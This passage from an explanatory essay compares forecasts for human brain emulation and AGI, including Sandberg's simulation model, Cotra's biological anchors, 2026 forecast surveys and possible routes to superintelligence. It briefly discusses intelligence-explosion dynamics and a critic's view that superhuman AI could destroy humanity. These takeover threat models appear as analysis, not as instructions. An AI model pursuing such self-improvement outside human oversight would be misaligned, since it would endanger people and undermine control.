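Kurzweil's dates were later and more definite. In 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain by 2023, at 2 × 10^16 operations per second. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity", explosive growth in machine intelligence, by 2045. The hardware prediction was too optimistic. A good consumer graphics card in 2023 delivered about a fiftieth of the predicted speed per $1,000, even counting 8-bit operations.

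Kurzweil's choice of a $1,000 computer delays the expected date as much as a change of route can. A $100 million supercomputer costs 100,000 times as much, so if speed rises in proportion to price, a $1,000 machine will match its speed about 25 years later. Anyone forecasting from computing power therefore has to state how much they assume somebody is willing to spend.

### Sandberg's model of emulation

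An emulation also requires a scan and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg therefore dates emulation by whichever requirement is met last:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

People tend to underestimate how long it takes for several developments to all arrive. If three each had an independent 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain year, the chance that all three had arrived by then would be 12.5 percent.

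Nobody knows any of the three dates, so Sandberg had a computer draw them at random 100,000 times. In each run, it chose:

- a level of detail, usually close to detailed electrophysiology, and the computing power that level needs
- a budget for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely
- a future trend in the price of computing, which came from fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data
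- a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning would begin
- the time from then until scanning succeeds, typically about a decade
- the time until researchers can interpret the scans, which could vary much more widely

Hardware arrives when the budget can buy a computer that runs one emulation at the speed of a real brain.

In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Emulation arrived by 2053 in a quarter of these runs and by 2080 in three quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4 percent. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

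Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data from the economist William Nordhaus and a version in which computing power grows exponentially without levelling off.

| Computing trend | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Usual last requirement | Runs in which computers never become good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | Hardware (56%) | 20% |
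| Nordhaus data, S-shaped curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | Neuroscience (51%) | 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Hardware | None |

The dates leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives, which makes the second row look too optimistic. Across all runs, the chance of emulation is about 40 percent by 2064 with the main data and about 25 percent by 2059 with the Nordhaus data. Sandberg warns against treating the share of failed runs as a serious estimate, but it is a reason to quote 2064 only with the condition that emulation arrives at all.

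The exponential version gives much later dates even though it has no ceiling, because it follows the slow average growth of the whole historical record rather than the faster growth after 2000. The data don't determine what computers will be able to do in the long run. In the main version, the 90 percent range for the computing power a dollar will buy in 2100 spans 37 factors of ten.

Some of the model's other assumptions now look doubtful. Sandberg left out memory because he expected computers to have enough of it many years before they had enough processing speed, but Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that memory and data transfer were the main hardware problems. He also put no limit on the scanning budget. A human brain would take so much imaging and proofreading that scanning should probably be the last technology ready in far more than 8 percent of runs. He says the model largely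 combines his own guesses, but it is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the date changes.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) misquote this result in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. They credit the 2064 date to the 2008 roadmap, when it comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper, and they omit the condition that emulation arrives at all. They say that language models drafted most of their text and that human reviewers had to correct wrong citations, so the reviewers may have missed this one.

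### Schons's dates

Schons bases his dates on current trends and conversations with dozens of experts. Writing in 2026, he thinks researchers could produce an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

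He calls these timelines optimistic. By his estimate, the mouse emulation could take up to ten years longer and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, and costs could easily be ten times higher. A human emulation might therefore arrive as late as the 2090s. His budget for the human emulation is lower than the roughly $100 billion he estimates a first human connectome would cost at today's equipment prices, so he seems to assume that those prices will fall a good deal.

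Sandberg's median of 2064 falls within this range, but he and Schons disagree about the likely cause of delay. Schons thinks about 20,000 graphics processors could run a human brain model made of very simple neurons, although they would spend most of their time moving data. He sees the shortage of biological data as the main obstacle. In Sandberg's model, emulation tends to come earlier when hardware isn't the last requirement to be met, so someone who agrees with Schons about hardware should shift the median earlier. But that person should also shift it later to allow for slower scanning, and it isn't obvious which change is bigger. The late 2040s look like an early date for a human emulation rather than a typical one.

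### Using the brain to date other kinds of AI

Some forecasters use the brain to predict when people will build AI that doesn't copy it. The best-known example is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra developed for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She used several biological quantities, or anchors, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

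One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for 30 years (about a billion seconds), the total is 10^24 operations. Training GPT-3 took around 3 × 10^23, so a forecaster who relied only on this anchor would have expected human-level AI from a training run little more than three times as large. Developers have since trained models with far more computation than that.

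The other extreme is to repeat everything that nervous systems have computed over the course of evolution. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014) is an online discussion of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which Bostrom estimated what re-running evolution on a computer would take. One participant, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calculated that a $500 billion project would fall short by 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, and that 35 years of hardware progress at the rate of the time would make up only five of them. Another participant pointed out that the estimate covered only the animals' neurons. The project would also have to test which simulated animals were the most intelligent, which could take even more computation.

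Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between these extremes. For these, she started with an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, then estimated how much data it would take to train it. She combined the resulting range with forecasts of cheaper hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Her median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to around 2040, because algorithms and training runs had advanced faster than she expected. According to Sarma and colleagues, modest changes to the model's assumptions can shift its dates by decades.

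Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejects the whole method. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he thinks the same is true of comparing their computation.

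Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power on a graph, but they have no good measure of the other two. He also argues that estimates of the computing power needed are likely to be too high, because they assume known methods and people keep finding ones that need less. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, by assuming that the computing needed for a given task halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky replies that new methods may use computing power completely differently, which a steady rate of improvement can't represent.

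Cotra's median shifted from 2050 to 2040, in the direction he predicted. Still, the brain's computing power seems to provide some evidence about the date. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with far more computing power than a brain uses have some reason for optimism, though this argument is too loose to narrow the date to a particular decade.

Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against forecasts of emulation. An emulation has to carry out the brain's own computations at the chosen level of detail, so estimates of the brain's computing power are the right ones to use. Forecasters have also used these estimates to predict the date of other AI, where they are less relevant.

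### AI forecasts in 2026

The following forecasts are from Sarma and colleagues, who completed their review in early 2026.

| Forecast | Central date | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Some forecasters, including leaders of major AI companies | 2027 to 2030 | AGI, with varying definitions |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | About 2033 | AGI, by specific criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions |
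| Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", March 2026 | About 2033 | Transformative AI, from trends in AI training and without any comparison to brains |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, 2023 | About 2043 | AGI or transformative AI |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Machines outperform humans at every task |
| The same survey | 2116 | Full automation of labour |

The last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Part of the gap is reasonable, because companies may take a long time to adopt a machine that can already do a job. American factories, for example, took decades to become much more productive after they first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than electric motors did, and 69 years is a very long delay for a machine that outperforms people at everything. The researchers' answers probably depended a good deal on the question's wording.

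Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a system with some ability first exists, the date when people use it widely, and the date when it visibly changes society. AI researchers usually forecast the first date and economists the last. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

Forecast dates have moved much closer. The researchers' date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. This could partly be a change of mood, and experts have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 2047 date fits that pattern, since it was 24 years away, but the Metaculus median does not, since it went from 50 years away to about seven.

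Most of these forecasts assume that investment and technical progress will continue, and that people will reach AGI by designing and training it. In an earlier survey that KatjaGrace summarises, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI, and allowed more than one answer. Forty-six percent of participants at conferences on general AI chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did. The conference participants had probably thought more about emulation, though they may also have been unusually keen on it.

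The central dates for AI, excluding the full automation of labour, therefore run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those for emulation run from the late 2040s to the 2060s, or to 2115 with Sandberg's slowest computing trend. The ranges overlap slightly, and someone who thinks AI research will stall could reasonably expect emulation first, but most current forecasts imply that AI will come first.

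### Could brain research bring AI forward?

The two routes may affect each other's dates, because copying a brain requires learning a great deal about how it works, and AI developers could use that knowledge before the copy is finished. According to KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI based on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. Bostrom worried that promoting emulation might lead to this sort of AI first. He thought such an AI could be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation, which would at least start with human motives, or an AI whose designers understood it from the beginning.

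In KatjaGrace's discussion, Christiano described a continuum between learning useful principles from brains and copying brains in detail. Better neuroscience might help people build machines that outperform humans in various fields while emulations are still too expensive to replace anyone. He thought this made emulation somewhat less likely to be the technology that mattered, unless scanning and computing improved quickly while understanding of the brain remained poor.

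One critic of emulation research argues that it is harmful on balance. The critic believes that AI much more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity, and that a true human emulation might help prevent this. But the critic expects researchers to solve the easier parts of the brain first, and those parts could include some of what makes the brain intelligent. AI developers would use the results long before anyone had emulated a whole person. If emulation researchers then used machine learning to fill the gaps in their model, they would probably end up with something capable but not very human. Secrecy wouldn't help much, because the project is too large and would take too long.

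The critic accepts that mapping the brain's wiring without trying to work out its learning rules might be safe or even helpful, and so might a model that reproduces electrical activity but can't learn. The argument would also be much weaker if researchers could go almost directly from very little knowledge to a complete emulation.

How much earlier AI would arrive depends on what developers learn from the brain. Suppose a discovery about the brain halved the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability. The computing used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so without the discovery, developers would reach the same point about five or six months later. A discovery that cut the requirement to a tenth would save around a year and a half. If growth slowed to a doubling every 18 months, the first discovery would save 18 months and the second five years.

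A discovery could matter more than this if AI lacks some ability that more computing power can't provide, and continual learning may be one. But AI has so far made little use of detailed findings about the brain, and emulation is still a small field. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, most of the knowledge needed to emulate a human brain will probably come too late to affect it. AI seems more likely to bring emulation forward than emulation research is to bring AI forward by more than a few months. The critic's worry is more serious if AGI is still decades away.

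### From human level to superintelligence

The time from human-level intelligence to superintelligence may depend on the route. An emulation can improve simply by running faster. Bostrom points out that if computers double in speed every 18 months, an AI can think twice as fast after 18 months even if nobody improves its software. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take ten doublings, or 15 years. The emulation would then do a year of thinking in under nine hours, which would make it weakly superintelligent. Its laboratory experiments would still take as long as anyone else's.

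Those 15 years might already have passed by the time the first emulation arrives. If hardware is the last requirement, the first emulation will only just fit on the best computer its makers can afford. In these runs of Sandberg's model, $1 million pays for at most one emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. Researchers would also have plenty of warning, because they could already have emulated smaller animals.

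If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers may already have been fast enough for decades. The breakthrough could then come suddenly, and people could immediately run the emulation very fast or make many copies. In the runs of Sandberg's model where this happens, the number of emulations that $1 million could pay for varies enormously. It is several billion or more in the top quarter of those runs, though Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take such cases. Speed would also be limited, because the parts of a simulated brain have to keep exchanging signals.

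Being able to copy a mind helps on either route. People can't directly transfer a skill they have mastered, but any number of copies of a program can start with the skills it has learned. Bostrom therefore expects the achievements of artificial minds to add up much more easily than those of people. However, a thousand copies of one excellent engineer would all have that engineer's blind spots.

Strong superintelligence, which thinks better and not only faster, requires changes to the mind's design. Schulman warned that the makers of an emulation might have little idea how to improve it. They could experiment on copies, and the emulation could help study itself, but the human brain did not evolve to be easy to edit. A person's skills might depend on millions of connections, none of which has a separate function.

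Developers of other AI already change its design, training and size, so they could continue the same research after it reached human level. The AI might also help them. In what writers call an intelligence explosion, each system designs a better one. The speed would depend on how much each system shortens the work on the next. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series is over within two years. If each takes 90 percent as long, the series takes ten years, and if improvements become harder as quickly as the AI becomes better, the pace never increases. Sarma and colleagues describe a more detailed model by Tom Davidson, which adds the cost of hardware and the efficiency of training. They conclude that people disagree about this transition largely because they disagree about how quickly AI can take over AI research.

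KatjaGrace suggests another reason to expect a sudden jump with emulation. Technology usually improves gradually because people have to invent each part of it, but an emulation would copy a finished design from nature. She compares this to picking the lock on a box that holds an advanced civilisation's technology. Years of better lock-picking would produce nothing useful until the box opened. The comparison works best if partly finished emulations are useless, which the critic of emulation research denies.

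An emulation of a typical person would begin at roughly human level in everything. AI built in other ways has much more uneven abilities. By 2026 it was far better than most people at mathematics but still struggled with open-ended judgement and housework. By the time such a system matches people at its weakest tasks, it will probably be far ahead of them at many others. So on this route, the date when machines outperform humans at every task may be almost the same as the date of superintelligence. If "humans" means the best human experts, the two dates are the same by definition, or very nearly.
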